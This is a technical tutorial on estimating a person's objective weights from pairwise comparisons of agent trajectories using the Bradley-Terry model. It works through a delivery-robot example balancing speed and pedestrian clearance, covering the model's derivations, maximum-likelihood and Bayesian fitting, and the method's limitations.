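# Learning objective weights from trajectory comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model

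## What is being learned, and why ask for comparisons?

Comparison-based preference learning methods estimate how much a person cares about each of several objectives. A program shows the person two behaviours of an agent (a robot, a vehicle, or software that acts on someone's behalf), and the person says which is better. From many such answers, the program infers a weight for each objective, using a statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model to relate the weights to the answers. Engineers then build an agent that pursues the objectives according to these weights.

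In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items on a scale of preference or importance using judgements about pairs of them. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a model for ranking chess players in incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model equivalent to Zermelo's in 1952, now called the Bradley-Terry model. By the early 2010s, roboticists were comparing recorded robot motions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues extended the method to continuous motion among other moving agents, such as cars in traffic. Their program generated each pair of manoeuvres itself, choosing the pair for which an answer would rule out the most candidate weights.

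### The delivery robot

The owner of a delivery robot that drives along a pavement might care about two objectives: speed and clearance from pedestrians. The two conflict in practice. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reports that people feel less comfortable the faster a robot drives and more comfortable the farther away it stays, though both relationships are only moderate. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) used a similar setting, in which people compared pairs of recorded runs of a robot crossing an open space with boxes and one person standing in it.

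A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run of an agent. Each trajectory has a score on each objective, and the list of these objective scores is written φ(τ). Robotics papers call them features. A score is usually a sum over the steps of the run, but it can be any function of the whole run, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). One example is the smallest distance to a pedestrian. Trajectory A scores 3 for speed and 1 for clearance, written (3, 1). Trajectory B is slower and more careful, and scores (1, 2.5).

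The weights, w, are one number per objective, and each number is how much one more unit of that objective is worth to the person. The program has to learn the owner's true weights, which are (1, 2). Weights can be negative for things the person wants less of. In the simulated pedestrian scenes of *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), for example, the true weights on five features were 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25.

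The utility of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its scores, w·φ(τ). Papers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, call the same quantity the reward or return of the trajectory. For the two runs:

- utility of A = 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5
- utility of B = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 6

The score difference, Δ = φ(A) − φ(B), is (2, −1.5), because A is ahead by 2 on speed and behind by 1.5 on clearance. The utility gap, u = w·Δ, is how much better A is than B for the owner. Here it is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1.5) = −1, the same as 5 − 6. The gap is negative, so B is the better run for this owner.

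### Why not ask for the weights?

We ask for comparisons because people find it hard to state their weights as numbers. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who assigns scenery a weight of 3, traffic a 2 and road surface a 1. If travellers could do this easily, a program could put the numbers into the weighted sum and compute the best route without any comparisons. But John and Edwards (1978), reviewing ways to estimate importance weights, called this estimation the most difficult task in applying weighted-sum models.

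One difficulty is that a weight depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an engineer records clearance on a scale ten times finer, so that A scores (3, 10) and B scores (1, 25). The owner's tastes have not changed, so the utilities must stay at 5 and 6, and the weight on clearance has to drop from 2 to 0.2. The weights now make speed look five times as important as clearance, whereas before they made clearance look twice as important as speed. An owner who says "clearance is twice as important to me" therefore hasn't specified a weight without also giving the units.

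An objective's weight also depends on the range over which the objective varies. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who cares most about salary but would still turn down a job that paid ten Finnish marks more and was worse in every other way. Decision analysts often rescale each objective so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 10. If the options hardly differ on price, the weight on price should shrink in proportion. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) works through the case of a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and looks at three cars costing between 15,900 and 16,100 dollars. When the 200-dollar difference is stretched to the full scale, the cheapest car wins, even though it beats neither of the others on anything else. Correcting for the narrow price range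 lowers the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins.

When people state weights themselves, they make this correction far too weakly. On an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, two of the studies that Monat collects found averages of 0.34, and in five of six experiments in another study the stated weights did not change with the range at all. The type of question made a large difference. One experimenter measured 0.12 when people rated importance directly, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they had to trade off one objective against another, which is much closer to choosing between two trajectories.

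Stated weights also depend on how the question is asked. Pöyhönen compared five standard methods that should in theory give the same weights, and they gave different ones. Subjects favoured the numbers each method presented, and their answers conveyed little more than a rank order. Most of the subjects were students with no stake in the result. In *A careful look at the importance of criteria and weights*, Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2013) asked participants to name the more important of two criteria and to choose between pairs of alternatives, then estimated weights from the choices. They concluded that there is reason to question whether people can reliably provide weights at all, and whether the larger weight indicates the more important criterion.

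Monat concludes, more mildly, that people can keep their intuitive importance weights if each scale runs from the worst to the best value they can imagine, not just across the available options. This may well work for the price of a car, but it requires two more numbers per objective, and few owners of a delivery robot could say what clearance score should count as the best. With comparisons, they don't have to answer that question, because they look at two runs and never see a unit.

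### The other ways of asking

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference, and that relative judgements tend to be more consistent over time than scores, which drift with mood. Both are reasons for the program to ask for comparisons instead of a score out of ten for each run.

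The person could instead show the robot what to do, but this is hard for many systems. Sadigh and colleagues give the examples of robot arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres. Even a competent demonstration can mislead. Bıyık and colleagues cite work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, in which case a car that copied its owner would not drive the way the owner wants.

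A third option is for an engineer to write down the weights and observe the resulting behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) note in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that rewards designed by hand often produce behaviour nobody intended. They also tried having a large language model write the reward function. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, the result was often no closer to the true reward than with no description at all. Weights learned from comparisons came out much closer on their three tasks, which were pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. A known reward function or a language model, rather than a person, answered the questions in those tests, so the results are stronger evidence that the method's calculations work than that people would find it easy to use.

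Comparisons have drawbacks too. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, a yes or no, which Bıyık and colleagues consider much less than a demonstration provides. They therefore start with a few demonstrations and use comparisons to refine what was learned. Some questions are also useless to ask a person, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In the interviews for *FARPLS* (2024), a study of people labelling videos of a robot arm picking up and placing objects, participants did not know which features to attend to or how much each should matter. They missed details, could not see contact force on video, and grew bored with near-identical clips. When Zintgraf and colleagues let people try several formats, most preferred ranking a growing list to judging isolated pairs. A ranking can be broken down into pairs of neighbours, so the same mathematics applies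 to it.

### What happens to the weights afterwards

Once the weights are known, the objectives can be combined into one number and optimised with ordinary methods. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this the known-weights scenario, in which the method produces a single policy (a rule for choosing an action in every situation) that the agent carries out. In robotics, the weighted sum typically becomes the reward for reinforcement learning, while in planning a solver optimises it. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes a dispatcher who balances duration, fuel and drivers' familiarity with a route. After learning the weights from pairs of solutions, the program can build routes for sets of stops whose routes the dispatcher has never compared.

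Learning weights is more useful than just collecting verdicts because weights can also score runs the owner has not compared. If the delivery robot could drive a run that scores (2.5, 2), which the owner has never seen, the weights (1, 2) would give it a utility of 6.5. That is higher than both A and B, so a planner would choose it. Errors in the weights also carry over to new runs. A program that had settled on (2, 1) would value A at 7 and B at 4.5, and would send the robot out at A's pace. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which run is best. For example, the weights (2, 4) give A 10 and B 12, so B still scores higher.

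### Three terms from probability

People do not always pick the better trajectory, so the link between weights and answers has to be probabilistic. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The simplest form of the Bradley-Terry model applies this function to the utility gap. Here σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the owner has a 27% chance of picking A and a 73% chance of picking B.

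The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of the person's answers if those weights were the true ones. If the owner picks B, the weights (1, 2) have a likelihood of 0.73, while the reversed weights (2, 1), which would make A better by 2.5, have a likelihood of 0.08.

The posterior is the probability of each candidate set of weights given the answers. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior, which is its probability before any answers, by the likelihood, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If (1, 2) and (2, 1) were the only candidates and each started at 50%, the single answer "B" would raise (1, 2) to about 91%.

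### What the method takes for granted

This approach rests on three assumptions. The first is that the objectives are known and scored correctly. Bıyık and colleagues follow common practice in taking the features as given and learning only the weights. But somebody has to choose the features and may leave one out. If the owner also dislikes hard braking and no score measures it, the program can only attribute the answers that braking influenced to speed, clearance or chance. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that a poorly chosen set gives an inaccurate model of the user. In their driving scenario, predictions improved when a neural network learned one additional feature from the same comparisons.

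Another assumption is that utility is a weighted sum with fixed weights. An extra unit of clearance must be worth 2 to the owner whether the robot is brushing past someone's elbow or is already across the street. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls this assumption very limiting, and recent work relaxes it in different ways. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows a person to answer that two trajectories are incomparable. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) goes further by pointing to goals that pairwise preferences can express and a single numerical reward cannot.

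The last assumption is that the answers follow a known probability rule. To work back from choices to weights, the program needs a rule for how often a person with a given utility gap will choose A. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry rule but concede that it can be limiting. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* simulated some users who judged uncertain outcomes by their average and others who distorted the values and the probabilities. For both groups, the learned rewards led to better decisions when the program assumed the rule that the user followed.

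## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn a choice into a probability?

### From strengths to weights

Bradley and Terry's original model gives every item a positive number, its strength. When items i and j meet, the probability that i wins is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a chess player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same probability, because only the ratio matters.

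This version works well when a few items each take part in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of an online arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million votes. But the owner of a delivery robot may see each run only once, and the program also has to score runs that nobody has compared. So the program calculates a run's strength from its objective scores. Springall proposed a model of this kind in 1973, in which each item's score is a weighted sum of known features.

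The strength of trajectory τ becomes exp(βw·φ(τ)), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the utility. The exponential keeps the strength positive even when the utility is negative. The probability then follows in three steps:

1. Put the two strengths into the original formula: P(A chosen) = exp(βw·φ(A)) / [exp(βw·φ(A)) + exp(βw·φ(B))].
2. Divide the top and bottom by exp(βw·φ(A)): P(A chosen) = 1 / [1 + exp(βw·φ(B) − βw·φ(A))].
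3. Since φ(B) − φ(A) = −Δ, this is 1 / [1 + exp(−βw·Δ)], which is σ(βw·Δ).

For the robot with β = 1, the strengths are e⁵ ≈ 148 for A and e⁶ ≈ 403 for B. A's share is 148/551, or 0.27, which matches the earlier calculation with σ(−1).

The choice consistency β sets how reliably the owner picks the better run. The chance that the owner picks the worse run, A, is 50% at β = 0, 38% at β = 0.5, 12% at β = 2 and under 1% at β = 5. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes raising β from zero to infinity as moving the model from completely random choice to perfect choice. The examples below use β = 1, but in practice a program has to assume or estimate a value.

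### The same formula from noisy perception

A second derivation offers an explanation for why the owner would ever pick the worse run, which strengths don't provide. It assumes that each run has a fixed utility for the owner, who perceives it with some error. Run A, with a utility of 5, might look like 4.3 on one viewing and 6.1 on another. The owner picks whichever run looks better at the time.

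If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, they also give the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this distribution, an error is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The density curve is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side, and the standard deviation is about 1.28.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. It turns the comparison into a race between two random waiting times. With β = 1, and writing U for a run's utility and s = exp(U) for its strength:

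1. Let Y be a waiting time that lasts longer than t with probability e^(−t). Then −ln Y follows the Gumbel distribution, because −ln Y is at most x exactly when Y is at least e^(−x), and this has probability exp(−e^(−x)).
2. The perceived utility of A is therefore U(A) − ln Y(A), which equals −ln[Y(A)/s(A)]. The same holds for B.
3. The minus sign reverses the order, so A looks better exactly when Y(A)/s(A) is smaller than Y(B)/s(B).
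4. Dividing by the strength shortens the wait. A's wait now lasts beyond t with probability e^(−s(A)t), and B's with probability e^(−s(B)t).
5. The probability that A's wait ends at about time t while B's is still running is s(A)e^(−s(A)t) × e^(−s(B)t) × dt, where dt is a very short interval. Adding this up over all t gives s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The errors are 1/β times as large as they are at β = 1, so an owner with β = 2 perceives each run with half the error.

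Pairwise comparisons cannot confirm that this is what happens in the owner's mind, because the errors affect the choice only through their difference. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that this difference must follow a logistic distribution for the formula to hold. Yellott found other error distributions that also produce a logistic difference, although he called them unappealing. Ruling out every distribution except the Gumbel requires people to choose among three options as well. Comparisons also cannot reveal errors that affect both runs equally. If the owner is in a good mood and overrates both runs by 2, the choice stays the same.

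### Thurstone's normal noise

Thurstone's 1927 method also assumes noisy perception, but with normally distributed errors. In the simplest version, called Case V, the errors have the same spread for every item. The probability of choosing A is then Φ(u/d), where d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

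The two models give almost the same probabilities for ordinary pairs. The table compares them with d = 1.7, which brings their curves close together.

| Utility gap in favour of the better run | Better run chosen, Bradley-Terry | Better run chosen, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ noticeably only when the question is very easy. At a score gap of 6, the owner makes a mistake about once in 400 answers under Bradley-Terry and about once in 5,000 under Thurstone. A careless answer to an easy question therefore counts more heavily against the true weights in Thurstone's model.

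Experiments have given little reason to prefer either model. Yellott describes a large set of pair comparisons, published by Dawkins in 1969, that both models fitted very well. Thurstone regarded the normal distribution as provisional and suggested trying others. The Gumbel distribution became prominent in statistics only in 1928, a year after his paper. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is preferred for ranking players because it fits the data better and makes the mathematics easier. Researchers still use both models. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), for example, includes both among the methods it compares.

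### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without any assumption about noise. His choice axiom, which covers choices among any number of options, implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Luce proved that choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy the axiom exactly when each option can be given a positive strength so that its probability of being chosen is its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

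Suppose the owner can also choose C, the earlier run that scored (2.5, 2) and has a utility of 6.5. The probabilities are then about 12% for A, 33% for B and 55% for C. Adding C makes both A and B less likely to be chosen, but B is still 2.7 times as likely as A, as it was when they were the only two options.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of prediction with 80 people recruited online, who chose routes across a grid. When there was one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. Under Luce's rule, the left route's share should have fallen to 23%, but 41% still chose it. People seem to have treated the similar routes almost as a single option. This is a problem for learning from demonstrations, where a person in effect chooses among every possible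 motion, but it cannot arise in the same way when the program shows only two runs at a time.

When all choices are between pairs, the axiom reduces to the product rule, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes as the classical test of the model for two-option choices. The odds of C over A must equal the odds of C over B multiplied by the odds of B over A. Here the odds of C over A are 1.65 × 2.72 = 4.48, so the owner should choose C over A 82% of the time. If the true figure were 60% and the other two odds were right, no set of strengths could reproduce all three.

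### Only the utility gap matters

The probability σ(βu) depends on the two runs only through their utility gap, so runs with utilities of 5 and 6 produce the same split as runs with utilities of 105 and 106. The owner chooses almost at random when the gap is close to zero and almost never picks the worse run when the gap is large.

The model therefore gives the same probabilities for any two pairs of runs with the same utility gap, however the gap comes about. Suppose run D scores (1, 3), so it is as fast as B and keeps farther from pedestrians. Its utility is 7, which is 1 more than B's, so the formula gives the owner a 27% chance of picking the worse run, just as it does for A and B. But choosing between A and B means giving up speed for clearance, while D is at least as good as B on both objectives. An owner who can see the difference in clearance should rarely pick B over D.

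He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models that allow for this. The choice probability in these models depends on the utility gap divided by a measure of how different the options are. If that measure is the straight-line distance between the objective scores, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for D and B but only 1/2.5 = 0.4 for B and A, so the first question is much easier. The drawback is having to choose or estimate the distance measure as well as the weights.

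The near-certainty at large gaps is also doubtful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers completely at random, because they expected people to make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. In their model, the probability of choosing the better clip never rises above 95%.

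### One wavering person or a divided population?

A 73/27 split can describe one owner who wavers. If the program asked the same question 100 times, and the owner forgot each answer before the next question, the owner would pick B about 73 times. The split can also describe 100 owners, of whom 73 always pick B and 27 always pick A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) covers both cases by defining the probability of an answer as the average, across people, of each person's probability of giving it. If every person's probability is 0 or 1, the average is the share of people who always give that answer.

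To distinguish the two cases, we have to ask each person the same question twice. The wavering owner would give the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, while the firm owners would always do so.

Sun and colleagues show what it takes for a population of firm people to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They discuss annotators, the people who compare a language model's responses, but the argument also works for robot runs. It needs three assumptions:

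- Each run has one true utility, which is the same for everybody.
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to each run's utility and always picks the run with the higher total.
- Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, whichever runs they compare.

B's true utility is 1 higher than A's, so an annotator picks A only if their bias favours A by more than 1. Under the logistic distribution, 27% of annotators have a bias that large. The mathematics is the same as for noisy perception, but here the randomness comes from differences between annotators rather than changes in one annotator's perception over time. Sun and colleagues note that randomness in the comparison itself also leads to this formula.

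This account treats disagreement as bias around a shared truth. That may be reasonable when annotators judge whether a response is accurate, but robot owners can simply want different things. Suppose 73 of 100 owners care only about clearance, 27 care only about speed, and none of them wavers. The program pools their answers to two questions. One compares A with B, where Δ = (2, −1.5). The other compares two runs with Δ = (1, −1), so the faster run leads by 1 on speed and trails by 1 on clearance. Both questions split 73/27 in favour of the more careful run. A split of 73/27 corresponds to a utility gap of about −1, so a single set of weights has to satisfy:

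- 2 × (speed weight) − 1.5 × (clearance weight) = −1
- 1 × (speed weight) − 1 × (clearance weight) = −1

The only solution is (1, 2). These are the wavering owner's weights, but none of the 100 owners has them. A planner using them would still choose run C, which is everyone's second choice. The speed-minded owners prefer A, and the others prefer B. These weights might be a sensible compromise for a robot that all the owners share, but they would be a poor choice for a robot that serves only one of them.

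Asking more varied questions would reveal the problem. For a pair with Δ = (1, −2), the weights (1, 2) predict that 5% of owners will choose the faster run, but 27% of these owners would. Finding out what each group wants is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise answers cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

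Some methods adjust the model for differences between people. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* describes versions that give each annotator a separate consistency parameter, so careless annotators' answers count for less. These versions still assume that everyone shares the same underlying scores, so they would not help with the two groups of owners. *MiCRo* (2025) instead combines several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward function for part of the population. For a robot with one owner, the simplest solution is to ask that owner all the questions.

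### Adding up the time steps

The Bradley-Terry formula takes one number for each trajectory, however that number is computed. In reinforcement learning, it is usually the sum of the rewards at each time step. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, used a neural network to predict a reward for every step, and put each clip's total into the formula. With a weighted sum of objectives, the reward at each step is the weights times that step's scores, and φ(τ) is the total of those scores over the trajectory. Summing rewards over steps lets the agent learn from a reward at every step, even though people judged only whole clips.

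Adding up the scores from each step is an additional assumption. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula treats a person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that giving later moments less weight would also be reasonable. The sum also lets good moments cancel out bad ones. Suppose one run scores 0.5 for clearance at each of two steps, while another scores 1 and then 0 because the robot brushes against someone. Both total 1, so if they are equally fast, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. An owner who watched the recordings would probably have a clearer preference. Scoring each run by its smallest clearance would separate them, but that score is no longer a sum over steps.

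The predicted probability also depends on the length of the clips. If A is worse than B by the same amount at every step, doubling the length of both clips doubles the utility gap from −1 to −2. The predicted chance of choosing A then falls from 27% to 12%, even though the robot drives the same way. This would be right if people added up what they saw over the whole clip, but they may not judge clips that way.

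## How are the weights estimated from the answers?

### Logistic regression on score differences

Once the owner has answered some questions, the program looks for the weights that make those answers most probable, a method called maximum-likelihood estimation. With β set to 1, the owner chooses the first trajectory of a pair with probability σ(w·Δ). This is the formula for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are the score differences and the coefficients are the owner's weights, so ordinary statistical software can fit them.

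Logistic regression software normally adds a constant, called the intercept, to the weighted sum, and this setting has to be turned off. An intercept would mean that the owner favours whichever run comes first, even when both have the same scores. Without it, two runs with the same scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and swapping the runs changes a 27% chance of choosing the first into 73%.

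Let yᵢ be 1 if the owner chose the first trajectory in answer i and 0 if the owner chose the second, and let pᵢ = σ(w·Δᵢ) be the predicted probability of choosing the first. If each answer depends only on its own pair, the probability of all the answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

ℓ(w) = Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

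Machine-learning papers usually minimise the negative of this sum, under the name of cross-entropy loss. To find the maximum, the program needs the gradient, which shows how ℓ changes as each weight changes:

1. For an answer with y = 1, the slope of ln σ(u) with respect to the utility gap u is 1 − p. For an answer with y = 0, the slope of ln(1 − σ(u)) is −p. Both equal y − p.
2. Since u = w·Δ, raising one weight by a small amount changes u by that amount times the score difference on that objective.
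3. The gradient is therefore Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)Δᵢ, the observed answer minus the predicted one, times the score difference.

Each answer pushes the weights in proportion to the probability the model gave the other option. At the true weights, the model gives A a 27% chance against B. If the owner picks A, the push is 0.73 × (2, −1.5), or about (1.46, −1.10), towards speed and away from clearance. If the owner picks B, the push is smaller and in the opposite direction, about (−0.54, 0.41). After 27 choices of A and 73 of B, the pushes cancel.

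The log-likelihood also has no false peaks. Along a straight line in any direction v, the second derivative of one answer's contribution is −p(1 − p)(v·Δ)², which is never positive. Each contribution is therefore concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, and so is their sum. As a result, a program that keeps climbing will approach the highest point from any start, if there is one. This depends on the utility being a weighted sum, and the log-likelihood can have several peaks if a neural network computes the utility instead.

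### Fitting the robot's weights

Suppose the owner answers two questions 100 times each, without remembering any earlier answers. Pair 1 compares A with B, with Δ = (2, −1.5), and the owner chooses A 27 times. Pair 2 compares run E with run F. E trails by 1 on speed and leads by 1 on clearance, so Δ = (−1, 1), and the owner chooses E 73 times.

With two weights and two different pairs, the model can match both tallies exactly. The utility gap that gives a probability of p is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. This is −0.9946 for 27% and 0.9946 for 73%, so the weights must satisfy:

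- 2 × (speed weight) − 1.5 × (clearance weight) = −0.9946
- −1 × (speed weight) + 1 × (clearance weight) = 0.9946

Adding 1.5 times the equation for pair 2 to the equation for pair 1 leaves 0.5 × (speed weight) = 0.4973. The weights are therefore about (0.99, 1.99), which differ slightly from (1, 2) because the tallies were rounded to whole answers. With a third pair, usually no weights would satisfy all three equations, and maximum likelihood would select the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

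A program that climbs the gradient reaches the weights less directly. At weights of (0, 0) it predicts that the owner would choose each run 50 times in 100, so the gradient is −23 × (2, −1.5) + 23 × (−1, 1) = (−69, 57.5). Because the owner mostly chose the slower run in both pairs, the program first makes the speed weight negative. A step of 0.01 times the gradient takes it to (−0.69, 0.58), where it predicts that the owner would choose A only about 10 times in 100. The owner chose A 27 times, so the next step raises the speed weight.

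The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the owner had chosen A 30 times instead of 27, it would be (1.29, 2.28). The standard errors, which measure the typical size of such chance variation, are about 0.8 for speed and 1.0 for clearance, even after 200 answers. They are this large because the two pairs involve nearly the same tradeoff. In pair 1 the owner gives up 1.33 units of speed for each unit of clearance, and in pair 2 exactly 1.

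### When the answers are too consistent

Maximum likelihood fails if the owner's answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose the program asks each question once, and the owner picks B and E. The weights (1, 2) give these two answers a combined probability of 0.73², or 53%. Doubling the weights to (2, 4) raises it to 78%, and (5, 10) gives 99%. The likelihood keeps rising towards 100% and has no maximum, so the software increases the weights until it reaches its iteration limit.

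The same happens whenever some set of weights is consistent with every answer, because scaling those weights up makes every answer more probable. Statisticians call this separation. It can happen even when a few answers are mixed. If the owner splits 27/73 on A and B but chooses E over F all 100 times, the program can keep adding (1.5, 2) to the weights. Each addition leaves the gap between A and B unchanged and raises the gap between E and F by 0.5.

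A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the answers "B" and "E" give a finite estimate of (−1.21, 1.13). The estimate is poor because the owner likes speed, but the weight on speed is negative. Both answers favoured the slower run, and the penalty doesn't favour positive weights over negative ones. An engineer who knows that the owner doesn't dislike speed could rule out negative weights before fitting.

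The penalty has the same effect as a normal prior on each weight, centred on zero, here with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Another option is to limit the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) limits the length to at most 1. The owner's weights have a length of 2.24, so they would shrink to (0.45, 0.89), and β would have to be 2.24 to keep the probabilities of the answers the same.

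### Keeping many candidates

Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights, but many sets are compatible with just two or three answers. Bayesian estimation instead assigns a probability to every candidate set. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) applies Bayes' rule after each answer, so the posterior from one answer becomes the prior for the next. The order of the answers does not affect the final posterior, as long as each answer depends only on its own question and the weights.

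The table tracks five candidate weight vectors for the delivery robot. All have a length of about 2.24, so they differ only in direction, and each starts with a probability of 20%. The last question compares B with C, the run that scored (2.5, 2).

| Candidate weights (speed, clearance) | After "B over A" | After "E over F" | After "C over B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| (1.58, 1.58) | 10% | 6% | 17% |
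| (1, 2) | 24% | 21% | 43% |
| (0, 2.24) | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| (−1, 2) | 32% | 37% | 9% |

After two answers, the leading candidate is an owner who dislikes speed, the same mistake as in the penalised fit, but the table shows that the lead is small. A third answer, in favour of a faster run, puts the true weights first without ruling out any of the other candidates.

Listing candidates becomes impractical with many objectives. Ten values for each of 20 weights would already make 10²⁰ combinations. Programs therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior, often with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

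1. Start from any weights that the prior allows.
2. Propose new weights by taking a small random step.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood at the proposed weights by the same product at the current ones.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current weights and repeat from step 2, thousands of times.

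In the long run, the program visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. After the three answers in the table, it would accept 65% of proposed moves from (1, 2) to (0, 2.24) and all proposed moves in the other direction. The program uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it doesn't need to add up the probabilities of all possible weights.

Sampling works best when the posterior has a single peak. Sadigh and colleagues rule out separate peaks by using a log-concave distribution over the weights, meaning that its logarithm is concave, like the log-likelihood above. Palan and colleagues start with equal probability everywhere inside a ball of radius 1. Following Sadigh and colleagues, they also replace σ(u) with a simpler but rough approximation, the smaller of 1 and eᵘ. For "B over A", the factor for the weights (1, 2) rises from 0.73 to 1, while the factor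 for (2, 1) stays at about 0.08. The ratio between the two factors hardly changes, but every candidate that agrees with an answer now gets the same factor, so "B over A" can no longer separate (1, 2) from (−1, 2).

The prior can also come from a demonstration. Palan and colleagues make the prior probability of w proportional to exp(β w·φ(τ)), where τ is the run the person demonstrated and β is a separate consistency value for demonstrations. If the owner steered the robot through a run that scored (1, 2), weights pointing in that direction would start with the highest probability. The formula does not account for the other runs the owner could have driven, so a high clearance score counts as evidence that the owner values clearance even if the pavement was empty and every possible run would have scored well.

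The spread of the posterior can itself be informative. Bıyık's thesis reports a simulated driving task in which one user preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses to keep up speed. The weights learned for these two users were more uncertain than those for people with ordinary preferences. The thesis plots the two users together, so some of the spread may reflect the difference between them.

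Keeping a distribution over the parameters gets harder as their number grows. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh assume the objective is a weighted sum in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, largely to keep the calculation manageable. Neural networks have far too many parameters for this approach, and Bıyık notes that training them by gradient usually gives only a single estimate.

### Cutting away half of the possibilities

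If the owner never made mistakes, the program would not need probabilities. "B over A" would mean that w·Δ is negative, so the clearance weight must be more than 1.33 times the speed weight. On a graph with one weight on each axis, this condition rules out everything on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and each answer still rules out a half-space.

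"E over F" requires the clearance weight to be larger than the speed weight. For an owner who likes speed, that already follows from "B over A", so this answer adds no information. "C over B" is more useful because it adds an upper limit: the clearance weight must be less than 3 times the speed weight. Together, the answers leave only positive weights with a ratio of clearance to speed between 1.33 and 3. The true ratio, 2, is in this range.

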